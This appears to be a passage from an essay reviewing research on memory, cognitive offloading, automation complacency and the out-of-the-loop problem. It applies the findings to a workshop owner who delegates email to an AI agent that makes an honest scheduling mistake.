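The best-known study of memory and AI writing is *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), by Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues. They assigned 54 people to write essays with a chatbot, a search engine or no tool, 18 to each group, and kept the groups the same for three sessions. Eighteen of the participants returned for a fourth session, in which the chatbot group wrote with no tool and the no-tool group used the chatbot. Kosmyna and colleagues also recorded participants' brain activity, and concluded that prolonged chatbot use may impair mental engagement and learning.

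According to a summary in *Coach not crutch* (Lira, Rogers and colleagues, 2025), participants who had used AI were less likely than the others to be able to quote a sentence from their own essay immediately after writing it. We would expect this from the generation effect if the chatbot had written many of the sentences.

In a commentary on the study, Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) object to much of the rest of it. They calculate that a design like this needs about 159 participants to detect a medium-sized effect reliably, and point out that some comparisons between essay topics use only two to four essays per group. They could not tell how Kosmyna and colleagues chose which brain measurements to analyse, or whether the analysis properly corrected for the number of comparisons. The paper's results section and discussion also contradict each other about which group quoted more accurately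 in the fourth session. The results of that session are therefore too weak to show whether the effects last after people stop using AI.

Stanković and colleagues also question whether quoting is a good test, because AI-written sentences may be more complex and so harder to repeat, and because someone can understand an argument without remembering its exact wording. This objection is especially strong for correspondence, where the facts matter more than the phrasing. Kosmyna and colleagues also asked participants about their arguments but did not report the answers, which would have been more informative.

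One of the critics' points fits the generation effect well. They note that people who had used a search engine could quote their essays as well as people who had used no tool, and they take this as evidence against the idea that relying on any tool does harm. People who look things up generally still write the sentences themselves. If these participants did, the result suggests that memory suffers when a tool does the composing, not whenever a tool helps. This is tentative because each group had only 18 people.

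### Learning to write and knowing what was written

Practising with AI can teach people more about writing than practising alone. Lira and colleagues gave 2,238 people a short lesson in clear professional writing. Some then practised on a cover letter with an AI tool that rewrote it, some practised without the tool, and some didn't practise. Everyone then improved another letter without AI. Those who had practised with the tool did better than those who had practised alone, by 0.38 standard deviations, although they had typed only about a quarter as much. The advantage was just as large a day later. When Lira and colleagues described the experiment to 150 other people, nearly two-thirds predicted that practising alone would teach people more.

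The AI tool seems to have helped by providing good examples. In another experiment with 2,003 people, those who only looked at a letter that AI had rewritten improved as much as those who had used the tool. In a third, with 2,997 people, those who practised with AI wrote letters that were 0.20 standard deviations better than those of people who practised with feedback from professional editors, although human judges were equally likely to offer both groups an interview.

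An AI model did the main scoring, but human judges also preferred letters by people who had practised with AI over those by people who had practised alone. The experiments covered one kind of letter and one short practice session, so they don't show what happens when people let an agent write for them over a year.

The results don't contradict the generation effect, because Lira and colleagues tested a skill, not memory for the letters people had practised on. The same qualities make different cover letters clear, so a person can learn from a good example and then forget its contents. But knowledge of one's own affairs consists mostly of particular facts, and a person can't learn the details of one delivery from a well-written message about another.

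An owner who reads the agent's drafts might therefore learn to write better but know less about their orders than if they had written every reply themselves. Writing every reply might not improve their writing much, because practice by itself had almost no effect on people's writing in these experiments.

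## Does a searchable record make up for what is not remembered?

On Thursday the supplier's message about the oak is still in the workshop's mailbox, along with the agent's reply. An owner who has never heard of the new date could find it by searching for "oak". If searching is good enough, forgetting does little harm, and it hardly matters that people remember their own words better than someone else's (the generation effect).

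People relied on outside records long before email, a practice psychologists call cognitive offloading. *Cognitive Offloading* (Risko and Gilbert, 2016) defines the term as using physical action to reduce the mental work a task requires, such as tilting one's head to look at a rotated picture or setting a phone reminder for an appointment. *PAUSE* (Alam, 2026) extends the idea to people who routinely let a language model reason, learn or communicate for them. It also draws on Shaw and Nave's (2026) distinction between offloading, in which people hand over a task but keep thinking about it, and "cognitive surrender", in which they adopt the AI's output with minimal scrutiny. An owner who checks the table's schedule and then tells the agent to accept the later date has offloaded the wording, while one who approves whatever the agent drafts has given up the decision as well.

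### Why people offload

Outside records work very well as memory aids. *Metacognitive training facilitates optimal cognitive offloading* reports that reminders can cut memory errors to a tenth or less in experiments, and that memory aids also help in everyday life. The 2026 meta-analysis *Meta-analytic investigations of the effect of cognitive offloading on memory-based task performance* found that offloading narrows the differences in performance between people. For example, in *Cognitive offloading reduces internal memory processing* (2026), children of 10 and 11 did as well as adults on a memory test when both could use a written list. A searchable mailbox might therefore help a forgetful owner more than an owner with an excellent memory.

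People are less good at judging how much to offload. According to *Take a load off*, they sensibly offload more when they have more to remember, but their opinion of their own memory influences them more than how good it is. Participants in these experiments generally underrated their memories and used reminders more than they needed to, while older adults tended to do the opposite. Some people may likewise delegate their mail because they assume they would forget it.

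### The Google effect

When people offload information, they remember less of what they expect to find again. Sparrow, Liu and Wegner made this idea famous in 2011 with four experiments published in *Science*. People who thought a computer had saved some information recalled less of it than people who thought it was gone, but they were better at remembering where to find it. Journalists and psychologists came to call this the Google effect, although The Hechinger Report points out that nobody used Google in the experiments.

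The finding has a mixed reputation because of a different experiment in the same paper, which tested whether hard trivia questions make people think of the internet. Participants answered easy or hard questions and then identified the colour of words on a screen. After hard questions, they were slower with words such as "Google", as if the meaning had distracted them. In 2018 Camerer and colleagues repeated this experiment with 234 people, as part of a project that re-ran 21 social science experiments from *Nature* and *Science*, and found no significant effect. Sparrow objected that they had shown each word too many times, changed an accompanying number-memory task, and used computer terms from 2006 that were now obsolete. *No conclusive evidence that difficult general knowledge questions cause a Google Stroop effect* describes a further attempt in Berlin that took account of these objections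 and also found no effect. After hard questions, participants took an average of 821 milliseconds to respond to internet words and 825 to others.

FORRT's *Google Effects on Memory*, an entry in a database of replications, lists one replication of the 2011 paper and correctly marks it as failed. But that replication, by Camerer and colleagues, did not repeat the experiments on recall, which are the ones that matter for correspondence.

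In a 2021 study by Schooler and Storm, participants began with a practice quiz in which they could consult the trivia they had saved. They later remembered less of what they had saved than of what they had deleted. The effect disappeared when the practice round showed that saving was unreliable. People seem to stop memorising once they trust that they can look the information up, and there is some direct evidence for this. *The effect of learning strategies on offloading decisions in response recall* reports that Kelly and Risko found people spent significantly less time studying word lists that they expected to have in front of them later. In the 2026 experiment, both children and adults recalled fewer words when they had expected to use the list, and they reported using memorising techniques less.

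*Reduced relational and item-specific processing in cognitive offloading* compares this to experiments in which researchers tell people they can forget certain items. People then seem to stop working on those items. An agent that answers and archives a message may have a similar effect, even on an owner who has glanced at the message, because it marks the matter as dealt with. Nobody has tested this with email.

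Another meta-analysis, *Google effects on memory* (Gong and Yang, 2024), found that the broader habit of intensive internet searching is associated with cognitive load and with "cognitive self-esteem", people's opinion of their own thinking. This is less relevant to messages, because an association between habits and self-image doesn't show what a person retains from one exchange.

People can partly avoid this forgetting if they know they will need the information. In an experiment in *Consequences of cognitive offloading*, participants who had to offload but knew that a memory test was coming remembered almost as much as those who could choose how much to offload. An owner who reads that the oak is late and realises that a customer will ask about it might make the same effort to remember. But that works only for messages whose importance is already clear.

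### Room for other things

Saving information can also help people remember other things, as Storm and Stone showed in 2015. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Saving Old Information Can Boost Memory for New Information*, students studied one file of words, either saved it or closed it without saving, and then studied a second file. They remembered more of the second file when they had saved the first. A repeat with 48 other students gave the same result, except that the benefit vanished when the researchers told them the saved file might not be available later. Scientific American reports that the lists had eight words and that saving a file of only two words did not help, presumably because two words are too few to interfere with remembering the second file.

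*Specifying the mechanisms behind benefits of saving-enhanced memory* (2021), a study by other researchers, replicated the benefit and extended it to learned movements, though in one of its three experiments people remembered less of the verbal material they had saved. So delegating messages with the timber supplier might help an owner remember what a customer said about the shape of the table legs. For someone with 40 messages a day, that could be worth more than remembering the delegated messages.

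It is uncertain how far this extends to a working week. *Digital amnesia* notes that the benefits may be brief and that most of the evidence comes from short word lists. The owner also benefits only by using the freed attention for something useful, and some will use it for more email. In these experiments, the saved file was unrelated to the new one, whereas the owner needs the oak's delivery date to think about the table.

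### Knowing that there is something to find

In the experiments so far, people knew what was in the store because they had read it themselves, and in many cases typed it, and a researcher then asked them for it. The workshop's owner never read the supplier's message and so doesn't know it is there. The customer's question, which is about a table, doesn't prompt the owner to search for a message about oak.

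Search works well for people who remember a little. An owner who recalls that the supplier wrote on Monday, but not what about, can find the message in seconds. Sparrow and her colleagues found that people keep this kind of memory, remembering where to find information but not the information itself. An owner who never saw the message has no such starting point. They are also unlikely to look, because people search when they notice a gap in what they know, and this owner believes they already know when the oak is due, unaware that their information is out of date.

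The owner could make it a rule to search the mailbox for messages about the timber whenever a customer asks about a delivery. That would have caught Thursday's mistake, and an agent could follow the same rule without being asked. Such rules work well for problems someone has foreseen. This one would not help if the supplier had written that the oak would come from another forest and be a shade darker than the sample the customer chose, unless someone had also made a rule about colour. Checking every outgoing reply against the whole mailbox would take longer than answering the mail by hand.

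The impressive results for reminders don't settle the question either, because a reminder appears at the right moment whether or not its owner is thinking about it, while an archived message stays out of sight until someone looks for it. Office workers in the 1990s learned this when they tried keeping unfinished business in special folders, and they gave the folders up. An agent can set reminders, but to set one for the oak it would have to recognise that the date affects the table, which it failed to do.

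### When the record is wrong

People who rely on searching also have to trust that the record is right, and the agent writes part of it. It adds its own replies to the sent folder and may also write summaries and calendar entries. If it created a calendar entry for a delivery that nobody had agreed to, the user might notice, or might assume they had agreed to it and forgotten.

Risko, Kelly and colleagues (2019), in *Offloading Memory Leaves Us Vulnerable to Memory Manipulation*, tested something close to this. Seventy-two students at the University of Waterloo listened to lists of about 20 unrelated words and typed each word into a text file. The screen then went dark for half a minute while they counted backwards in sevens. When the file came back, they wrote down the words they had heard, using the file if they wished, and rated their confidence in each. The first three lists went normally,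 but during the counting for the fourth, the researcher secretly added a word at the top or in the middle of the file.

All 72 students wrote down the added word. On average they were 79 per cent confident that they had heard it when it was in the middle of the list and 46 per cent confident when it was at the top, compared with 89 per cent for the real words on that list. The researchers then asked whether anything about the final list had stood out. Only 8 per cent of the students with the added word in the middle clearly described the change, compared with 36 per cent of those with it at the top. The researchers then told the students that they might have added a word and asked them to pick it out. Of those with the word in the middle, 28 per cent succeeded, compared with 53 per cent of those with it at the top. About 5 per cent would have succeeded by guessing.

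Students who copied down the added word did not necessarily believe it had been on the original list. Nineteen of the 72 wrote it down but gave it a confidence of zero, so they may have thought their job was to copy the file. Risko and colleagues addressed this in an experiment where 120 students saw each word on the screen and judged whether it had been on the original list. With the file available, 78 per cent of students accepted the added word, and students accepted 98 per cent of the real words.

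The added words also got into people's memories. Later in the same experiment, the researchers took the file away and tested the students again without warning. Nearly half said that the added word had been on the final list, compared with 70 per cent for real words from that list and 4 per cent for words that had never appeared. In a smaller experiment with 40 students, the figures were 60 per cent for the added word and 66 per cent for real ones. If the same happens with a calendar, an owner who reads a false entry once may later remember agreeing to it, and so have no independent memory to correct the record with.

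The students did feel less confident about the added words, and even those who accepted one in the middle of the list took about half a second longer over it than over a real word. It is unclear whether such a short hesitation would make anyone open the original message.

The change in these experiments was probably easier to catch than an agent's error would be, because the students had typed every real word themselves less than a minute earlier. An owner may look at a calendar entry weeks after the exchange behind it. The list had no theme, so the added word fitted in as well as any other. Risko and colleagues suspect that people would be quicker to notice a word that clashed with its neighbours, such as "apple" in a list about sleep. An order for curtains would stand out in a workshop's diary in the same way, but an agent's mistakes are more likely to be plausible entries, such as a delivery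 on the wrong Tuesday.

Other features of the study suggest the opposite. Nothing depended on getting the words right, and the students had no reason to suspect that anyone was tampering with the file. The researchers only added words and didn't change or remove any, so the results can't be applied directly to a wrong date or a missing message.

### Does a warning help?

Most people who use an agent know that it makes mistakes. In *On our susceptibility to external memory store manipulation*, Pereira, Kelly and colleagues (2021) tested whether such knowledge protects people. They used the same procedure but, after the fourth list, told some participants about the word the experimenters had added to the file. They then added a word again on a fifth list. In another experiment, they told half of the participants before the fourth list that the file would not be available, which gave these people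 a reason to memorise the words. Everyone still got the file, with an extra word in it.

| Participants | Situation | Accepted the added word | Accepted the real word before it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 students | Fourth list, no warning | 94% | 100% |
| 32 students | Fifth list, after learning of the change | 72% | 100% |
| 160 people online | Fifth list, no warning | 58% | 88% |
| 160 people online | Fifth list, after learning of the change | 41% | 90% |
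| 160 people online, separate experiment | Expected to have the file | 66% | 94% |
| 160 people online, separate experiment | Expected not to have the file | 44% | 91% |

The students in the first experiment judged words one by one, while the people online had to type the words out and were told to leave out any they thought had not been on the list. The online results are more convincing because those people could not accept the added word out of a habit of saying yes.

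Both kinds of warning helped people tell real words from added ones, and neither made them noticeably more likely to reject real words. Even so, 41 per cent of people who had just learned that the researchers had altered their last list accepted a word the researchers had added to the next one. A general notice that an AI can make mistakes is much vaguer than that warning, and people may have read it months ago.

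The result for people who expected to do without the file is more encouraging. It suggests that people who read their mail as if they will have to remember it are more likely to notice a false entry later, even if the record is always available. Pereira and colleagues note that the file's unexpected return may instead have made people wary. Participants who said they had relied more on their own memory were also less likely to accept the added word, but they reported this after the test, so some may have said it because they had caught the change.

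Some people were harder to convince. In the first online experiment, those who rejected the added word on the fourth list had accepted 80 per cent of the real words on the earlier lists, compared with 93 per cent for everyone else. An owner like this would catch more of an agent's false entries but would also waste time questioning accurate ones.

### Defending answers one did not give

A false record can also mislead people about their own decisions. Psychologists call it choice blindness when people fail to notice that someone has swapped their choice for another. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) surveyed people's moral opinions, secretly altered some of their answers, and then asked them to explain their views. Many participants missed the change and argued for the position they had originally rejected.

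Risko and colleagues describe a related experiment in which Cochran and colleagues (2016) had people watch a crime and report what they had seen, for instance by picking the culprit from a line-up. The researchers later showed them doctored versions of their own reports. When the participants gave evidence again, the doctored details influenced what they said.

If people can defend an opinion they never held, an owner could presumably defend a promise an agent made for them. A customer who asks why the workshop confirmed the old date might get a sincere explanation of a decision the owner never made. This would be similar to the experiment in which people mistook a chatbot's ideas for their own after writing them up. But opinions on moral questions are often vague, and the survey's participants lost nothing by changing sides. An owner who has to explain a missing table has a strong reason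 to look at the thread, and the timber's arrival date is a fact they can check.

### Who knows what

People don't need to know everything if they know whom to ask. Daniel Wegner, one of the psychologists behind the 2011 paper, called this transactive memory. The Wilson Quarterly gives the example of a wife who remembers the family's Social Security numbers and a husband who remembers when the cars need an oil change. Sparrow and her colleagues were not alarmed by people treating the internet as another partner of this kind.

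In Wegner's account, partners in such an arrangement have to do more than store information. They have to keep track of who knows what, pass new information to the person responsible for it, and be able to get it back from each other when they need it.

An agent that can search the mailbox is good at retrieving information. The owner partly meets the requirement to know who knows what, because they know the agent has the mail. But the couple's arrangement works because each partner knows which topics the other looks after. The wife doesn't know when the car is next due for a service, but she knows it needs one. Similarly, the owner can ask about the oak order because they know it exists. They would not know to ask about a subject that first came up in a message they never saw, such as a new customer's complaint.

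Passing on new information is the weakest point. The husband who looks after the cars will tell his wife if the garage needs to keep her car over the weekend, because he knows she was planning to drive somewhere. The workshop's agent did not pass on the supplier's news, so the owner had no chance to make the connection that the agent missed. The owner creates the same problem for the agent by not telling it about a phone call.

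People may also misjudge how much they themselves know. Adrian Ward, a marketing researcher at the University of Texas, found that people who use the internet to fill gaps in their knowledge come to think they have better memories than others. The World Economic Forum's *How can the internet change our perception of our own intelligence?* (2021) reports that they also wrongly predict they will do better on later tests without the internet. Ward studied online search, not agents. If the effect carries over, an owner who gets a quick, correct answer to every question they ask the agent could easily feel on top of their orders, including the ones they haven't thought to ask about.

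## What happens to understanding when people supervise instead of act?

The workshop's owner used to answer the mail and now supervises an agent that answers it. Factories, power stations and airlines made a similar change decades ago, and it led to the out-of-the-loop problem, the difficulty of taking over a process that automation has been running. In slides from 2000, Endsley divides the problem in two. People have trouble detecting that the system has failed, and then working out what state it is in. The workshop's owner would face both difficulties. Nothing marks Thursday's reply as wrong, and if the customer rings to complain, the owner has to piece together Monday's exchange before explaining anything.

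### The work that automation leaves behind

The classic account is *Ironies of Automation* by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983), which is mainly about industrial plants. Designers automated whatever they could and left the rest to the operator, who had to watch the automatic system and take over when something went wrong. But a process that needs a person to take over is usually behaving oddly, so the operator needs more skill than usual, despite having had less practice than before automation.

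The operator loses, among other things, long-term knowledge of how the process behaves. People acquire this knowledge by using it and seeing the results, and they find it harder to recall if they rarely need it. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of the time relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later operators would not have those skills. The workshop's owner knows from years of experience that if the oak arrives late, the table will be late too. Someone who bought the business with the agent already answering the mail might take much longer to learn which suppliers tend to deliver late.

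The operator also loses working storage, Bainbridge's term for knowledge of the current state of the process. It consists largely of predictions and decisions the operator has already made, and it takes time to build up. Operators who ran plants by hand came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what was happening. Someone who takes over suddenly must act on very little information.

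Working storage is the closest match to what the owner lacks on Thursday. If they had dealt with the supplier themselves, they might have decided on the spot to warn the customer and start another job first. They can still read the supplier's message in the mailbox, but they won't find that decision there because nobody made it.

Two of Bainbridge's smaller points also apply to correspondence. Automatic control can hide a developing fault by compensating for it until the fault is too big to control, so Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to fail obviously. An agent that sends a courteous, confident reply similarly hides a problem. Bainbridge also wondered whether operators would learn less from a display so clear that they didn't have to think about it. If so, people might learn less about the day's mail from a very good summary than from a mediocre one, but this is only speculation.

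*Ironies of Automation* is a five-page argument that draws on other people's studies and examples from plants and cockpits but reports no original experiment. Its central concern persists in a recent review, *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, which describes an "automation conundrum" in which a more reliable system leaves its supervisor less able to notice critical information and step in.

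### Stopping the task to ask questions

To test such claims, researchers need to measure what a supervisor knows before anything goes wrong. Endsley's method, the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), does this in a simulator. The researcher freezes the simulation at a moment the participant can't predict, blanks the screens and asks questions. A pilot might be asked for the aircraft's altitude, whether another plane is a threat, and where that plane will be in a minute. The researcher compares the answers with what was true in the simulation at that moment.

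A researcher could do something similar in the workshop by phoning the owner at an unexpected time on Wednesday and asking them to answer questions without opening the mailbox.

| Level of awareness | Question | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | When is the oak due? | The later date that the supplier gave on Monday |
| Comprehension | Which orders does that affect? | The customer's table |
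| Projection | What will happen if nobody does anything? | The table will be late and the customer won't expect it |

The questions would have to cover other orders, including some where nothing had changed, or the owner would guess that something was wrong with the oak. People who write their own replies also forget things, so the researcher would need a comparison, such as the same owner in weeks when they answered their own mail.

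The method would work less neatly here than in a simulator. A question about the oak might prompt the owner to check the mailbox and learn what they had missed. Since owners can normally look things up, it would be fairer to run a second version with the mailbox open, recording whether they searched and how long they took. None of the experiments below used either version, so any conclusions about an owner's awareness have to be inferred from them.

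### Facts without their meaning

*The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (Endsley and Kiris, 1995) reports the best-known experiment on the out-of-the-loop problem. Participants made navigation decisions with the help of an expert system, a program that uses stored knowledge to make recommendations. The experiment compared five levels of automation, from lowest to highest: people decided by themselves, the system advised them, it acted if they agreed, it acted unless they objected, or it decided without them. The system then failed, and participants had to decide unaided.

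People with low situation awareness took longer to decide after the automation failed. How much awareness people lost depended largely on how much control they had kept. According to Endsley's later accounts of the experiment, people who had used the automation still perceived the basic facts but had poorer comprehension of what those facts meant for their goals.

Endsley and Kiris considered several explanations for the loss of understanding, including poorer vigilance and changes in the feedback people received. They concluded that the most likely cause was a shift from active to passive processing, because people watching a system choose a route don't have to work out what each fact implies, as they would if they were choosing it themselves. The review *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* cites an experiment by Carmody and Gluckman that also found heavy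 losses of understanding at higher levels of automation when the task was complex.

The middle level, where the system acts if the person agrees, corresponds to draft mode. If the result carries over, an owner who reads and approves the agent's Monday reply could give the right date for the oak on Wednesday without having thought of the table. A researcher who asked only about dates would conclude that draft mode had kept the owner informed. But the people in the experiment were working on an unfamiliar problem in a laboratory, whereas an experienced furniture maker may connect the oak with the table without trying.

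### Eighteen experiments

In 2014 Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and two colleagues combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. They counted a system as more automated if it did more within one of four stages (acquiring information, analysing it, deciding and acting) or if it took on a later stage. Few experiments reported the size of their effects, so the team ranked the conditions in each one by degree of automation and by the measure being studied, then correlated the two rankings. A correlation of +1 would mean that every step up in automation raised the measure, and −1 that every step up lowered it.

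| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

More automation generally helped while it was working and hurt once it stopped. The team calls this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. The correlations show only the direction of the effects, so they can't be used to predict how much worse a person will do after a breakdown.

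The evidence on awareness is weaker than the evidence on performance. Awareness fell with more automation in five of the 11 experiments, didn't change in four and rose in two. The team also counted certain mistakes, such as following wrong advice, as signs of lost awareness. Critics of the concept object to this circular reasoning, which makes it harder to say that lost awareness caused the mistakes. The team advised caution about the awareness result, and the workload result was not statistically reliable.

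The most interesting finding for correspondence is that the harm seems to begin when a system recommends or carries out actions. Six of the experiments compared such a system with one that only helped people gather or analyse information. In these six, more automation correlated with better normal performance (+0.68) but worse performance after a breakdown (−0.90). The team explained this partly by the generation effect, arguing that people who choose their own actions stay better informed.

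That −0.90 rests on little evidence. Judging by the results for individual experiments, only two of the six seem to have tested people after a breakdown, and both came from members of the team that did the meta-analysis. The sharp change is still plausible, and it agrees with what the navigation experiment found about control.

Some researchers had hoped that intermediate levels of automation would avoid the problem. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) describes them as a way to keep operators involved. The 2014 team doubted that any level was free of risk, and advised that people keep at least some part in deciding and acting where it matters that they can take over.

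### A newer test with air traffic

*Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025) compared software that helps people make decisions with software that decides and acts for them. In the study, 204 students at the University of Western Australia controlled simulated air traffic for three half-hour sessions. For half the students, the software highlighted every pair of aircraft flying at the same height on converging paths, and the student decided which pairs would come too close and moved one of the aircraft. For the others, the software found and resolved the conflicts itself. In both groups, the software missed six of 30 conflicts, which the students had to catch.

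Students whose software normally resolved conflicts between aircraft took 12.1 seconds longer to deal with the ones it missed, but they were not reliably less likely to catch them. They also trusted the software more and raised fewer false alarms.

In the two groups combined, students were less likely to catch a missed conflict when they had recently felt busier or more tired than usual, although tiredness made no clear difference among those whose software normally resolved the conflicts. Delegating mail might therefore help owners catch missed conflicts if it leaves them less busy or tired, but not if they fill the time with more work. Griffiths and colleagues did not measure situation awareness, so their results can't show why the second group was slower.

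### The dispute over control rooms

Most of the experiments in the meta-analysis used students, and only three used experts in realistic simulations. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested the lumberjack effect with licensed crews in a full nuclear power plant simulator. The crews worked through realistic procedures with a computerised aid whose share of the work varied. Their awareness rose as automation increased, and Jamieson and Skraaning found no effect on workload or on how crews handled failures. They warned designers against applying results from simple tasks to complex work.

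Members of the meta-analysis team, including Wickens and Onnasch, replied with five objections in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (DOA stands for degree of automation). Their main objection was that the aid never failed. The fault was a plant valve that did not close, and a working aid might well help a crew deal with it.

They also objected to the measure of awareness, for which crews rated how important various readings were. An operator can know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open, and SAGAT tests the second kind of knowledge. The workshop's owner surely knows that delivery dates are important, but on Thursday they need to know the actual date.

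The other objections were that the experiment had only eight crews, did not measure routine performance, and gave too little weight to the operators' own opinions. The operators reported more out-of-the-loop problems with more automation, as the lumberjack effect predicts. In *The Harder They Fall?* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning answered each objection and kept their sceptical conclusion.

The two sides have evidence about different situations. The nuclear experiment suggests that skilled crews can cope with a fault in the plant while a heavily automated aid is working. The comparable event in the workshop is the late oak, and an agent that flagged it might leave the owner better informed than a quick skim of the inbox would. The laboratory experiments mostly concern failures of the automation itself, such as the agent confirming the old date. They are more relevant to Thursday's mistake,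 but their participants were usually beginners.

Awareness might also have risen in the control room because automation freed the crew's attention and they had nothing else to do, so they could focus on the plant. The owner, however, delegates the mail to focus on building furniture. The meta-analysis did not find that extra tasks made a clear difference, but it had few experiments to test this.

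Jamieson and Skraaning had argued earlier that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones, and that experiments on simple tasks can't reliably predict behaviour in them. That would be a reason not to apply either set of results to correspondence. Even Wickens and colleagues consider the question open for complex work, though they note that aviation accident reports often name lost awareness as a possible cause. Those reports leave out flights on which a crew lost awareness but recovered in time, or on which nothing happened.

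### What this predicts for an inbox

If the boundary holds for correspondence, it falls between summarising and drafting. An owner who reads the agent's summary and decides how to answer would keep most of their ability to take over, while one who approves drafts would lose more of it. An owner whose agent also sends the replies would lose still more, since they may not see the decision at all. Siegler, who still writes every reply himself, would be on the safer side of the boundary.

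However, the experiments on automated information gathering probably understate what people can lose when an agent decides which messages they read. In the air traffic experiment, the software highlighted some aircraft but left all the others on the screen. An agent that sorts mail can move a message out of sight, and an owner who never sees it cannot analyse it or decide what to do about it.

Drafting may also be less risky than its place in the scheme implies, at least for some messages. If an owner deletes "that's fine" from a draft and asks the supplier to send half the oak now, the owner has made the decision, even though the agent wrote the first version. The degree of automation depends on both the agent's settings and what the owner does with the draft.

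Email also leaves much more time to react than flying does. Schwarz cites data suggesting that drivers of automated cars need about 15 seconds to regain control and up to 40 to steady the car. Such delays, or the 12 seconds in the air traffic experiment, make no difference to a furniture maker whose customer would happily wait an hour for a correct answer. Bainbridge noted that people can be impressive problem solvers when they are not under time pressure, and an owner who knows there is a problem will usually have time to solve it.

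People who delegate their messages also have a written record, which few pilots could consult in an emergency. A business owner can read the thread with a supplier and learn exactly what the agent agreed to. Catching up on everything takes much longer. At 40 messages a day, an owner who has been out of touch for ten working days has 400 messages to read, plus the replies. The record is therefore more useful for understanding one order than for learning how the whole business stands.

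The slower pace adds another difficulty, because there is no single moment of failure. In most of these experiments, the automation breaks down or misses something while the person is sitting in front of it. The air traffic software also sounded an alert if two aircraft came too close. In the workshop, the mistake starts on Monday, when nobody connects the oak with the table, and becomes a false promise on Thursday. The owner gets no signal to take over, and the mistake might stay hidden until the customer clears a space in the dining room.

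Other people act on what the agent has said before its owner notices a mistake. If the owner discovers after a week that the agent gave a customer the wrong date, the customer may already have sold their old table and invited guests. Correcting the date doesn't undo this, whereas an operator who brings a plant back under control has largely dealt with the fault. So for correspondence, how quickly people recover matters less than whether they realise in time that they need to, but most of the laboratory experiments measured only the speed of recovery.

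### Taking the work back

If the owner does realise and decides to sort out the week's orders by hand, their knowledge will be out of date, and they may also be less willing to persevere. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, using three randomised trials, each about 15 minutes long, with 1,222 people.

In the first trial, people worked through 12 problems with fractions. Some had a chatbot beside the problems. It already had the answers, so they could type "answer?" and receive one. The researchers then removed the chatbot without warning and gave everyone three more problems. Participants could skip any problem and were not penalized for wrong answers, so the researchers treated skipping as a sign that someone had stopped trying. The second trial repeated the first with improvements, and the third used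 reading comprehension questions from practice material for an American university entrance test.

| Trial | People analysed | Solved after using AI | Solved without ever having AI | Skipped after using AI | Skipped without ever having AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first trial | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second trial | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

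The first trial probably exaggerates the harm. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, which removed weak participants from the group without AI but kept weak participants in the AI group who had copied the chatbot's answers. In the second trial, they based exclusions on a test given before the AI was available. The gap in correct answers shrank from 17 points to 6, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically reliable. The reading trial found both effects again, with a smaller sample.

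Liu and colleagues suggest that people who get answers in seconds start to find unaided work slow and tiring, and that people who never struggle with a problem don't find out what they can do. Either could happen to an owner who is used to asking the agent and now has to read a long thread about table legs. But lack of practice may explain much of the gap in correct answers. Before the final problems, the people without AI had just worked through 11 or 12 others themselves in the fraction trials, and five in the reading trial.

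The trials also leave open several questions about correspondence. Participants did the final problems immediately after losing access to the AI, so the effect might fade within an hour or build up over months. The fraction problems and reading passages tested skill and effort, and participants had all the information they needed on the screen, whereas the owner's main problem is not knowing what has happened. The owner also has a stronger reason to persist, because they could lose a customer, while participants received the same pay however they performed.

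How people used the chatbot seems to have mattered. In the second trial, 61 per cent of those with the chatbot said they mainly asked for answers, and this group solved 65 per cent of the final problems. People who mainly asked for hints or explanations solved 76 per cent, about the same as those who had never had AI. This comparison was not randomised, and more capable or more motivated people may have preferred hints, although the groups had done about equally well beforehand. The difference is at least a reason for the workshop's owner to ask the agent which messages are about the table, and read those, before asking it whether the table will be late.

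## Why do people check less as an agent proves reliable?

An owner who has just started using an agent will probably read every draft with some suspicion. After three months without a complaint, they may approve drafts in batches or let the agent send them without review. This can lead to automation complacency, which means checking too little, and automation bias, which means following a system's wrong suggestion or missing a problem because the system didn't flag it.

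Either complacency or automation bias could let Thursday's mistake through. A complacent owner never opens the draft that confirms the old date. An owner with automation bias opens it, half remembers that the supplier wrote about a delay, and assumes the agent took this into account. Persuading the second owner to open more drafts would help little. In practice the two problems overlap, since someone who expects the agent to flag trouble also has less reason to look for it.

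### Watching the automation while doing something else

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence that complacency harms performance. Forty people used a flight simulation on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. They kept a moving marker on target and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic routine monitored the aircraft's systems for malfunctions. The routine missed some malfunctions, and the participants had to catch those.

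For some participants, the routine caught a constant share of malfunctions, either high or low. For others, the share switched between high and low every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, participants with the constant routine had become much worse at noticing the malfunctions it missed. They caught about a third, while those with the changing routine caught about four-fifths.

The difference disappeared when participants had nothing to do but monitor, and they detected failures very efficiently however reliable the routine was. So the failures were easy enough to see, and people missed them because they were attending to other work. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey's 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, likewise puts attention at the centre of both complacency and automation bias.

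This is a problem for anyone who delegates their mail, because they do it to free themselves for something else. An owner who watched the agent all day might catch nearly everything, but could have answered the 40 messages themselves in that time.

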